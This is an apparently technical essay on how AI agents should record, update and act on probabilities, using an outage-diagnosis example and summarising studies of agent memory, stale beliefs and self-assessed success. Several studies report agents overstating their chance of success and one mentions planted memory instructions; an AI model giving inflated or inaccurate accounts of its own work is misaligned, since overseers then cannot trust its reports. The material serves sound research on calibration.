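| Claim | A database settings change probably caused the outage that began at 14:10 on 6 October 2026. |
| Probability | 70%. Faulty software update: 25%. Anything else: 5%. |
| Basis | Two errors in the database log, at 14:09 and 14:10, name the changed setting. The software update went out in the same hour. Network logs not checked. |
| Date | Estimated at 17:30 on 6 October 2026, from logs up to 17:00. |
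| What would change it | Restore the old settings on a test copy of the site. If the errors stop, raise the probability to about 90%. If they continue, lower it to about 20%. |

The last field also lets the agent check its own number. If x is the probability that the errors will stop, the present estimate should equal the average of the two possible later ones:

0.90x + 0.20(1 − x) = 0.70

This gives x = 0.71, so the agent should expect the errors to stop in about seven cases out of ten. If that seems far too high or too low, at least one of the three estimates is wrong.

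The fields for the basis and degree of certainty have some experimental support, since labels helped this information survive compaction. Kwon tested certainty expressed in words such as "unconfirmed", but didn't test percentages. The reason to include a number is still that a later session can copy it exactly.

The claim also includes "probably" because, in the access tests, agents often ignored a warning placed beside a flat statement but were more cautious when the statement itself was tentative. They might also ignore a labelled certainty field next to a flat claim. The compaction tests don't rule this out, since they measured only whether the uncertainty survived and not whether anyone acted on it. Putting the uncertainty in both places is a sensible way to combine the two results, but Kwon didn't test it.

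Adding a date to a note is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited to a pilot with ten records. A model that had a date field always filled it in, but the pilot didn't measure whether dates improved later decisions. A date also can't replace detecting that a note is outdated, and it doesn't correct a lesson that an agent drew from a lucky result.

Only indirect evidence supports including a field for what would change the estimate. Liu, Hao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write running notes, and rewarded notes that reduced its uncertainty about a chosen question. When the question was the final answer to the task, average accuracy was 77.7%, slightly below the 78.9% without this reward. They suspect that the reward encouraged the model to settle on an answer too early. When the question was what progress it had made and what information was still missing, accuracy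 rose to 81.2%. The study tested a training method rather than a field in a note, but it suggests that a note is more useful when it makes clear what the agent still needs to find out.

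## Updating a recorded belief when outcomes and new evidence arrive

The next morning's session will often have evidence that the note's author didn't have. Revising the 70% correctly requires knowing the earlier probability, which evidence it already includes, and how far to trust that evidence.

### One update, worked through

The better note lists the evidence behind its estimate, including that the software update went out in the same hour as the outage. Suppose the morning session finds a deployment record showing that the update finished eight minutes before the site went down. Under Bayes' rule, the session multiplies the note's probability for each cause by the chance of this timing if that were the cause, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

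Suppose that 60% of the outages an update causes within an hour of finishing start in the first ten minutes. If something else caused the outage, an update that finished in the hour before it was equally likely to finish at any point in that hour, so the chance that it finished in the last ten minutes is 1/6.

| Cause | Before | Chance of this timing | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings change | 0.70 | 1/6 | 0.117 | 42% |
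| Software update | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.150 | 55% |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 1/6 | 0.008 | 3% |

The software update is now the most likely cause. The session could use 1/6 only because the note recorded that the estimate already accounted for the shared hour. Without that entry, it might have used 1/48, on the reasoning that an unrelated update could finish at any time in an eight-hour working day. That would have counted the shared hour twice and put the probability for the software update at 91%.

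How far the probabilities should move also depends on how reliable the evidence is. If there is a 50% chance that the deployment record's clock was wrong and the recorded time is uninformative, the probability of this timing, given the software update, falls from 0.60 to 0.38. The settings change then remains more likely than the software update, at 53% to 43%.

A note that says only "the settings change caused the outage" leaves the session to guess where to start:

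| How the session reads the note | Settings change, before | Settings change, after |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, with the basis recorded | 70% | 42% |
| Flat claim, taken as certain | 100% | 100% |
| Flat claim, taken as 99% | 99% | 96% |
| Flat claim, ignored, with the two main causes equally likely | 50% | 22% |

A probability of 100% leaves 0% for every other cause, and zero multiplied by anything is zero, so no evidence can change it. Ignoring the note is also a mistake, because it throws away what the database log showed, but it is a much smaller one. If 42% is right, ignoring the note worsens the expected Brier score by 0.04, and treating the claim as certain worsens it by 0.33.

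### Lessons written after bad luck

Agents also revise their beliefs after seeing how their own actions turned out, but a single outcome is often weak evidence. Suppose one tool succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and another in 145 of 240. If the better tool fails once more, its success rate drops from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other's 60.4%, so the agent should keep using it. People often make the mistake of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew when making it. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described this error, called outcome bias, in 1988.

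In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether agents write this error into their notes. The experiment used 256 invented "worlds", each a recurring task such as sending invoices, with two interchangeable tools. In the log, the better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent had used one of the tools, and the experiment assigned the outcome, either a success or a temporary failure. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then saw the full log, the result of the previous run and one memory note, and named the tool it would call first.

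The lesson writers used the prompts from ReasoningBank, a published memory system with separate prompts for successes and failures. Nakayashiki tested 11 models and published the protocol, prompts and analysis code before the main run, which produced 90,084 valid answers.

After the better tool failed by chance, readers given the resulting lesson chose the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs. The rate was 0.4% both for readers given an irrelevant note and for readers given a lesson from a successful run. All readers had the same log and knew about the failure, so the lesson added no new observation about the tools.

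Three printed examples suggest how this happens. In each, the lesson recommends trying the other tool after an error within a run, but the reader follows this advice at the start of the next run instead. For instance, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should try the alternative "in the same run", but its reader switched a run later. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a better lesson from a similar failure: "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Nakayashiki didn't measure how common either kind of lesson was.

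The lesson had this effect only when it came with a reported failure. When the same lesson followed a successful run, readers chose the worse tool in 0.2% of cases. No note in the experiment repeated the failure without giving advice, so the harm could come from the advice or from reading about the failure twice.

Good luck did much less damage. After the worse tool succeeded by luck, readers chose it in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. One possible reason is that ReasoningBank's failure prompt requires the model to explain why the run failed and how to prevent it, which presupposes that something should change. After a lucky success, the log itself contains evidence against the worse tool.

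In half of the worlds, the log included a sentence stating that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points there and 18.1 points in the other half. The two halves were different worlds, so the comparison doesn't prove that the sentence caused the difference. Without the sentence, a reader could suspect that the tool was still broken, so Nakayashiki doesn't call switching a clear error in those worlds. But with success rates of 84.2% and 60.4%, switching is the better choice only if the chance that the better tool is still broken exceeds 28%, even if a broken tool always fails. According to the prompt, both tools were operational that day, and readers with an irrelevant note hardly ever switched.

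### Differences between models and writing instructions

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instructions. The first added three sentences telling the writer to judge the decision only on what the agent knew beforehand, not to treat a single outcome as proof, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The second used the same neutral prompt after successes and failures, and invited the writer to say if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often readers chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance.

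| Model | Original prompts | Three sentences added | One neutral prompt | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
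| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both changes helped on average, but neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The neutral prompt has more neutral wording than the original and also gives the option to change nothing, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. Each model also read only its own lessons, so Opus may have written better lessons than Qwen or been better at ignoring bad ones.

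Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 followed a planted, unexplained instruction to use the worse tool in 0 and 4 of 1,024 answers, respectively. Yet unlucky lessons misled both in more than 10% of runs. A developer who tests an agent's memory only with planted instructions could miss this problem.

When the tools succeed 84% and 60% of the time, the extra switching after one bad lesson lowers the next run's chance of success by less than 3 percentage points on average. But the better tool fails by chance in 7% to 20% of its runs, so an agent that works for months would face this situation repeatedly.

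The experiment doesn't show what happens when lessons accumulate over those months, since each reader saw one note and made one choice between two tools. It also doesn't estimate how often real agents face such choices. None of the failures meant that a tool had really broken, so the changed instructions might also stop an agent from learning from a failure when it should. Claude Opus 5.5 did much of the design and analysis while also being a test subject, though a fixed rule rather than a model scored the answers.

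### Carrying a probability from step to step

A lesson written only in words doesn't show how much one outcome changed the writer's belief. An agent can show this by writing a new probability after every piece of evidence. Murphy (2026) built a forecasting agent that does this, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*). It starts at 50% and takes up to ten steps, such as searching the web or reading a page. At each step, the model writes a belief state: a probability, a confidence level (low, medium or high), the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. It must also explain why the probability changed.

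One record concerns whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025:

| Step | Probability | What the agent found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Nothing yet |
| 1 | 5% | Attempts to rename places usually fail |
| 2 | 65% | The US president had signed an order, and Google Maps had changed its label |
| 3–8 | 65% | Nothing conclusive |
| 9–10 | 28% | WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which take years to update |

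WorldAtlas didn't adopt the new name in time. A reader can check each of the agent's revisions in the record. Going from 5% to 65% multiplies the odds by 35, so the agent treated the news as 35 times as likely if WorldAtlas was going to adopt the name as if it wasn't. That is a lot for an order that doesn't bind a private website. The original 5% was probably too low. The agent also stayed at 65% through six steps of searching that found no sign of the new name, even though this was weak evidence against adoption.

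These checks are possible because the probabilities are on record, but the model chooses each number itself, and nothing in the system makes its revisions follow Bayes' rule. The final probabilities from five runs on this question had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is why the system averages five runs.

Murphy then removed parts of the system and measured its accuracy on 400 past ForecastBench questions, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model. The Brier Index in the table is 100 × (1 − the square root of the average Brier score). Higher scores are better, and a forecaster that always says 50% scores 50.

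| Version | Prediction-market questions | Questions from data series | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent, without market prices | 77.1 | 61.8 | 69.4 |
| No belief state | 74.6 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
| All searches at once | 78.7 | 51.9 | 65.3 |
| No web search | 68.7 | 61.1 | 64.9 |

Removing the belief state lowered performance by 3.0 points on average. On the data questions, the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.175. Murphy's statement in one passage that the belief state helps even more than web search holds only for the data questions. On market questions, removing search lowered performance by 8.4 points, while removing the belief state lowered it by 2.5.

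The agent could see its full history throughout, so the result shows that keeping a belief state can help even when the agent still has all its evidence. Whether a later session could manage with the belief state alone remains untested. Changing how much the model could think made no significant difference, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come merely from writing more. Murphy removed the belief state only as a whole, so the benefit could come from the probability, the evidence summary or the list of open questions.

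### When it helps to weigh sources

Murphy's agent has to judge how much each search result counts, but a memory system can calculate the new probability with a formula. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested a memory system called Nous, which stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as each company that might be a person's employer. When a message asserts a value, Nous multiplies that value's probability by the message's reliability r. It multiplies the probability of each other value by an equal share of 1 − r, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

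On LoCoMo, a standard set of questions about long conversations, this made no difference. Singh replaced the formula with a rule that keeps the newest value and compared the two on 385 questions. A judging model accepted 72.5% of the answers with the simple rule and 69.6% with the formula, while their scores on a stricter word-matching measure were within a point of each other. People in these conversations seldom contradict themselves, and Nous had given every message the same reliability. When all messages count equally, the formula mostly follows the latest or most repeated one.

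Singh then had a model estimate the reliability of each statement from its wording. Confident statements received 0.95 on average and hedged ones 0.23. The new test had 60 invented scenarios in which statements about a fact changed or conflicted. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Method | Confident statements are the true ones | Confident statements are the false ones |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with estimated reliability | 100% | 0% |
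| Keep the newest value | 67% | 42% |
| Language model reads all the statements | 90% | 17% |

The perfect score owes much to the design, since four of the five kinds of scenario made confident wording a sign of truth. The formula also treats hedges oddly. Suppose Nous gives a 10% chance that Alice is an administrator and a 90% chance that she is a viewer, and someone says that "maybe" she is an administrator. With a reliability of 0.23, the calculation is

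0.10 × 0.23 / (0.10 × 0.23 + 0.90 × 0.77) = 0.03

so the remark lowers the probability of what it suggests from 10% to 3%. A tentative statement is usually weak evidence in favour of its claim. When there are only two possible values, r should be above 0.5 for any source that is right more often than wrong, however hesitant it sounds.

A claim's wording is an especially poor guide to its reliability when the source is another language model, because models hedge so few of their wrong answers. An agent would do better to judge reliability by where the claim came from and how often that source has been right. Singh's test, which used no language model, supports using source reliability. The formula was right every time when it received each source's true reliability, but 67% of the time when every source was given the same reliability. Simply keeping the newest value was right 74% of the time.

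### Noticing that a belief is out of date

All of these methods need the agent to notice that new information bears on an old belief. This is easy when someone says that Alice is no longer an administrator, but people often don't announce that a fact has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work and, months later, asks for advice about a broken leg. The later message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that plans the user's commute should take the injury into account.

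The STALE benchmark contains 400 such scenarios. In half, the new message concerns the same fact as the old one, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. In the other half, it concerns a different fact that undermines the old belief, as with the broken leg. The messages appear in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens. For each scenario, a system has to answer a direct question about the old belief, respond to a request that wrongly assumes the belief still holds, and handle a task that depends on the new situation. In each cell below, the first figure is for changes to the same fact and the second is for changes to a different fact.

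| System | Direct question | Request assumes the old belief | Task depends on the new situation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with mem0 | 17% / 3.5% | 1% / 0% | 22% / 6.5% | 8.3% |
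| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

When asked directly, Gemini could nearly always say that the user had moved, yet it usually went along with a request that assumed the old address. Newer models may do better, but the outage agent could make the same mistake if an engineer writes, "Since the settings change caused this, please draft the apology to customers." It might draft the letter despite having evidence that the settings change wasn't the cause.

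LightMem, the best of the existing memory products that Chao and colleagues tested, had more trouble using new information than finding it. It retrieved the new message for 77.5% of the requests that assumed the old belief, but still failed 99% of those cases. When new information arrived, LightMem often found the conflicting old memory, but classified only 3.3% of these old memories as needing an update.

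CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, updates stored memories when new information arrives. A model decides whether each related memory still holds, has a replacement, is out of date or is now unknown, and later answers can use only the memories that pass this check. This raised GPT-4o-mini's benchmark score from 8.7% to 68.0%. CUPMem's designers also built the benchmark, so the score may overstate how well the method works. On tasks that depend on the new situation, CUPMem still did worse than Gemini.

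STALE also treats an old belief as either valid or outdated, which is too crude for some of its cases. In one, a user who had got used to life in Portland finds a desert scorpion in a boot. That is good evidence that the user has moved somewhere hotter, but they could be on holiday. A memory that stored a probability could record this uncertainty, and the assistant could ask whether they had moved.

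### Tracing what depends on a withdrawn note

When an agent withdraws a belief, it also has to recheck the conclusions it drew from that belief. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, trace their method for doing this to truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle described in 1979. These programs record the reasons for each conclusion and withdraw it when those reasons no longer hold.

PACMI links notes that support or use one another. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, PACMI marks the Sydney address as superseded, then follows its links to other notes. Any claim based on that address now needs verification, and a recommendation based on that claim is treated only as a historical record. A note that resembles the old address but doesn't depend on it stays active.

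On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best alternative made 29. Most of this advantage came from a step that checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact. On the 100 questions that assumed one, PACMI made 3 errors with the check and 50 without it. Following the links mattered less. When PACMI did not follow them, errors over all 300 questions rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old notes and the answering model usually saw five entries, so it could often work out the consequences itself. The links might matter more in a large memory, but the agent would also have to find them, whereas Wang and colleagues supplied them in this test.

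If an agent has recorded probabilities, it can recalculate a conclusion instead of only marking it as doubtful. Suppose the outage note had recorded that the two database errors raised the probability of the settings change from 40% to 70%, which multiplied the odds by 3.5, from 2/3 to 7/3. If an engineer now finds that the same errors appear every day, they were never evidence, and the agent can divide the odds by 3.5 again. The 70% goes back to 40%, and the 42% that included the deployment record becomes 17%. If the note had included only the final 42%, the agent would have had to start over.

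The agent should add the new figure below the old one instead of overwriting it. In the PACMI tests, a system that rewrote its notes in place answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI answered all of them correctly. The agent also needs its old estimates to check its calibration. When the engineers establish the cause, it should score the 70% forecast it gave that afternoon, which it can't do if it kept only the last revision.

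## Acting on self-assessed probabilities over many steps

Suppose the engineers establish that the software update caused the outage and ask the agent to repair the site. The repair takes ten steps, including copying the database, restoring the old version and redirecting customers. Whether the agent should go ahead depends on the chance that all ten steps will work.

Suppose a repair takes ten independent steps and fails if any one of them fails. If each step works 95% of the time, the chance of success is 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60. If the agent has recorded each step as 99% reliable, it calculates 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90.

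Suppose also that a successful repair is worth 100 and a failed one costs 200, in whatever unit the company uses. If the chance of success is p, the expected value of going ahead is

100p − 200(1 − p) = 300p − 200

which is positive only when p is above two thirds. The agent believes that p is 90% and expects to gain 70. Since p is really 60%, it goes ahead at an expected loss of 20.

The gap grows with the length of the task:

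| Steps | Chance that all work, at 95% each | At 99% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

An error of 4 percentage points is easy to miss in a single step. Stating 99% instead of 95% worsens the expected Brier score for that step by 0.0016, while stating 90% instead of 60% for the repair worsens it by 0.09. A short track record doesn't reveal the error either, because an agent that is 95% reliable gets through 20 steps without failing 36% of the time. An agent should therefore score its forecasts for whole tasks as well as single steps.

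### Correlated steps, repairs and checks

Steps often succeed or fail together. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two steps that depend on the same toss of a fair coin. If both steps work only on heads, each works half the time, so 50% is a calibrated estimate for each. Multiplying the estimates gives a 25% chance that both work, but the actual chance is 50%. If one step works only on heads and the other only on tails, the estimates are still calibrated, but the steps never both work.

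Correlation can make a long task safer than the product suggests. Suppose the agent understands the site's setup in 90% of repairs and each step then works 99% of the time. In the other 10%, it misunderstands the setup and each step works 59% of the time. The average step still works 95% of the time, but the chance that all ten work is

0.9 × 0.99^10 + 0.1 × 0.59^10 = 0.814

The failures are concentrated in a few bad repairs, so more of the other repairs succeed. Going ahead is now worth 44 on average, though the average reliability of a step hasn't changed.

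The product also assumes that failed steps are never repaired. If the agent notices and repairs half of them, the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5%. The chance of success rises to 0.975^10, or 77.6%, and the expected loss of 20 becomes a gain of 33, not counting the resources used for checking. But if checking also leads the agent to break 1% of the steps that had worked, the chance of success falls to 70.4% and the gain to 11.

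Overconfidence about each step makes the product of the step probabilities too high, while positive correlation between errors makes it too low. Lin and colleagues measured both effects. On short chains of questions, overconfidence had the larger effect, and errors were correlated in only one of four conditions, and only slightly. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with a limit of 50 steps, the agents' errors were clearly correlated. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the steps' actual success rates underestimated the chance of getting that far without an error.

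### Predicting success before, during and after a task

An agent can avoid multiplying the probabilities of each step by directly estimating its chance of completing the whole task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. For each of three models, all since superseded, one session attempted the task and a separate session estimated the chance of success. The second session could read the code but couldn't test the solution. The table gives the average stated probability and the AUROC.

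| Model | Tasks solved | Before the attempt | Reviewing the result | Looking for bugs in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% / 0.62 | 73% / 0.58 | 61% / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% / 0.53 | 77% / 0.51 | 62% / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% / 0.64 | 61% / 0.55 | 47% / 0.64 |

Gemini solved 22% of the tasks but predicted a 77% success rate when it reviewed its finished work. Across the models and the three kinds of estimate in the table, Brier scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.77, all worse than the 0.25 that always saying 50% would score. Always stating each model's actual success rate would have scored between 0.17 and 0.23.

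Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable. For 87% of the tasks, all three models agreed beforehand on whether success was more likely than not, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

In all three models, the estimate made before the attempt separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary review did. This is surprising because the reviewer could see the finished solution as well as the task. The abstracts of the preprint and the ICLR version both say that the earlier estimate "tends" to discriminate better and that the differences are not always significant. The results call for more caution than that, because none of the differences within a single model was significant. If timing made no difference and the three models' results were independent, the earlier estimate would still do better in all three one time in eight. The results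 weren't fully independent, because the models attempted the same tasks.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the reviewer stop accounting for how hard the task is. In one example, the task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the attempt, the model gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk: it might have the wrong name for an option. After seeing a tidy solution, it gave 82%, but the solution failed. The example fits the explanation but can't show how often this happens.

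Estimates made during the task were no more useful. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. GPT's fell from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. Confidence fell about as much on tasks the agent went on to solve as on those it failed, and Claude's fell slightly more on the tasks it solved, by 46 points compared with 38. An agent that gave up whenever its confidence dropped would therefore have abandoned many attempts that were going to succeed.

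Claude's average estimate then rose from 17% to 61% when it reviewed the finished solutions. A finished solution shows only the result, without the mistakes and dead ends that appear in the record of an unfinished attempt. The prompt for unfinished attempts also asked about signs of confusion, which may have lowered those estimates further.

### Asking the agent to look for bugs

The ordinary reviewer had to judge whether the solution was correct. In another version, the reviewer had to look for bugs before giving a probability. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Among failed solutions, the share given a probability of 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. The bug search cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review.

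A general drop in confidence could explain the better calibration, so Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the estimates fell more for failed solutions than for working ones. GPT's estimates fell by 11 to 12 points in both cases. The bug search therefore gave no new information about which solutions would fail. A statistical correction of the ordinary estimates gave a much lower calibration error of 0.01.

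Searching for bugs seems to have helped the other two models tell failures from successes. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failures and 5 for successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. The difference between failures and successes was not statistically significant for either model, but one example shows how the method can work. A solution that failed had added a missing identifier to a list of fields in a library catalogue. The ordinary reviewer found the change sensible and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer that looked for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out of its output, and gave the solution a 25% chance.

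### Reasonable decisions from inflated estimates

An overconfident agent could still make good decisions if it discounted its own estimates. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* by offering each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining earned nothing. Every tested model could solve the same half of the tasks, and none could solve the rest. Accepting every contract therefore earned nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would have earned an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

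For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Nearly all of a model's decisions could be predicted from whether the stated probability was above a cut-off, which could vary with the money earned so far. The cut-offs were above the 50% break-even point, so the models were somewhat cautious given their own estimates. They still accepted too many contracts because the estimates were too high.

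This is good evidence that the estimates caused most of the poor results, but weaker evidence that the models decide rationally. Barkan and colleagues fitted the cut-offs to the same decisions the cut-offs were meant to explain. The models also wrote the probability and the decision in the same reply, so the decision may have followed from the number just written. Asking for a decision without a probability would test whether the models use such estimates when nobody asks for them.

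After accepting a contract, the model learned whether its program had worked. The prompt also included a statement that a past failure meant the model had been overconfident. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. All of the models continued to predict success more than half the time on average, although they could complete only half of the contracts.

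Sonnet's profits rose even though its estimates became no better at separating the tasks it could do from those it couldn't. The estimates were already somewhat informative, but that made little difference while it accepted almost every contract. An agent can earn more by becoming more selective, even if it has learned nothing new about particular tasks. For example, a model that accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the others earns 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = $0.20 per contract, whereas accepting all of them would earn nothing.

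In another experiment, ten models worked on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of programming problems, and gave a new estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. They gained confidence quickly on tasks they would solve but also slowly on tasks they would fail, so by the later steps their estimates distinguished between the two less well than at the start. Most of the OpenAI models became somewhat better at making this distinction. The models that reasoned before answering did no better than those that didn't.

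The Sonnet models' confidence rose during the task, while that of the models Kaddour and colleagues tested fell. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but who made the estimate may also matter. The Sonnet models rated their own attempts while still working on them, whereas in the other experiment a fresh session read the record of an attempt it had not made. Nobody has compared the two arrangements on the same tasks, so it would be unwise to rely on either a rise or a fall.

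### Methods for carrying uncertainty through a task

If agents can't simply state their chance of success, a program might estimate it from what happens at each step. Averaging the uncertainty of the steps is simple, but it can understate doubt about an early decision when later steps follow from it. Suppose the outage agent blames the settings change in 65% of runs and the software update in 35%, then always reverses whichever it blamed. The second step looks certain and lowers the average, just as an answer looks certain once the reasoning has settled on it.

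Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate the uncertainty that belongs to a step from the uncertainty it inherits. For two decisions y₁ and y₂,

H(y₂) = H(y₂ | y₁) + I(y₂; y₁)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out the possible decisions are and is zero when only one is possible. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains once the earlier decision is known. The second is the mutual information between the decisions, which is the inherited part. In the example, the first term is zero and the second is 0.93 bits, the full entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities of 65% and 35%.

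UProp estimates these terms by sampling. It normally runs the task ten times, and at every step it draws ten possible decisions and follows one. If the possible decisions at an earlier step differ widely, later steps inherit more uncertainty. On a set of Linux tasks, UProp had an average AUROC of 0.771 across five models, compared with 0.748 for the best method that averaged the steps. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several facts, it scored 0.628 against 0.593. Leaving out the inherited uncertainty lowered the score on the Linux tasks by 4 to 7 points.

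UProp's main drawback is the amount of sampling it needs. At a hundred sampled decisions per step, a 50-step task needs 5,000, and the agent may not be able to rerun actions that affect the real world. UProp also measures how much the decisions vary, which isn't the same as the chance of failure, because ten runs may use ten different commands that all work.

A learned calibrator avoids repeated runs by using records of past tasks. It is a small model trained to predict whether a task succeeded from features of its record, so it needs a supply of records already marked as successes or failures. Training on outcomes accounts for correlated errors and successful repairs, because the outcomes already reflect them. One example is Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), the method in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. Lin and colleagues report that its features range from the overall course of a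 task to the stability of single steps, and that its developers tested it on eight benchmarks, including transfer to new subjects.

Both methods estimate whether something is wrong without saying what the agent should believe instead. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, keep the alternative answers so that the agent can return to them. Each alternative has a weight and a set of numbers from the model's activations. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises the weights. In one version of the method, the new weight of alternative i is proportional to

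old weight × e^(ρᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the network's judgment of how far the evidence favours that alternative. This has the same form as Bayes' rule. For the deployment record that the outage agent found, Bayes' rule would set e^ρ to 3.6 for the software update and 1 for the other causes. LProp's network learns its values from examples, however, so nothing guarantees that they are the right ones.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested LProp with two small models on four sets of questions. One session answered from private evidence, and another received the alternatives and some new evidence. LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight comparisons, ranging from 0.62 to 0.85, and also gave the best answers. On average, it used 71% fewer tokens than UProp. With Qwen3-8B, keeping the activations produced more correct final answers than passing on only probabilities or a short text summary.

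These tests favoured LProp somewhat, because its network had trained on questions of the same kind, while UProp needs no such training. LProp also needs access to the model's activations, and its network may need retraining if the model changes. The better outage note already uses the simpler idea behind LProp by listing the other causes with their probabilities.

### What is known about long tasks

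Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers and found no shared set of agent runs from different fields for comparing methods that estimate success during a task. Their experiments covered four models and up to 50 steps, but left out UProp and HTC. UProp needs repeated sampling, which the recorded runs didn't include, and rebuilding HTC would have tested their own version rather than the original. LProp was tested on only a few rounds of evidence. No method has therefore been shown to work better than the others over long tasks, even though HTC was tested on eight benchmarks.

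The experiments give reason to distrust the simplest approach, which is to repeatedly ask the agent for its chance of success. Its answers didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. That baseline can be informative because an agent still working after 40 of its 50 permitted steps often fails.

Combining estimates from different points in a task can also hide errors. Suppose an agent states 60% at step 5 of many tasks and succeeds in 75% of them, and also states 60% at step 40 of an equal number of tasks and succeeds in 45%. Together, the 60% estimates look perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues found that their agents became overconfident late in the task and that combining the estimates hid this. Comparing the average estimate with the success rate at each stage reveals such a drift.

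Late steps are also hard to study because few runs reach them without an error. If each step independently has a 95% chance of success, only about 77 of 1,000 runs are still free of errors after 50 steps. A developer may therefore have very little data about the end of a long task, even with plenty about the start.

### When to act, check or ask

An agent with a usable probability can compare the expected values of its options. In the repair example, suppose the agent could first test the whole repair on a copy of the site at a cost of 25. The test shows for certain whether the repair will work, and the agent goes ahead only if it will, so the expected value is 100p − 25. Suppose also that an engineer could do the repair instead, with a 95% chance of success. That option is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 85 before paying 65 for the engineer's time, and 20 after.

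| Option | Expected value | If p is 60% | If p is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go ahead | 300p − 200 | −20 | 70 |
| Test first | 100p − 25 | 35 | 65 |
| Ask the engineer | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The agent should go ahead when p is above 87.5%, because the expected value of going ahead (300p − 200) is then greater than that of testing (100p − 25). It should test when p is between 45% and 87.5%, and ask when p is below 45%, where asking beats testing. If no engineer is available, it should stop when p is below 25%, because testing then has a negative expected value.

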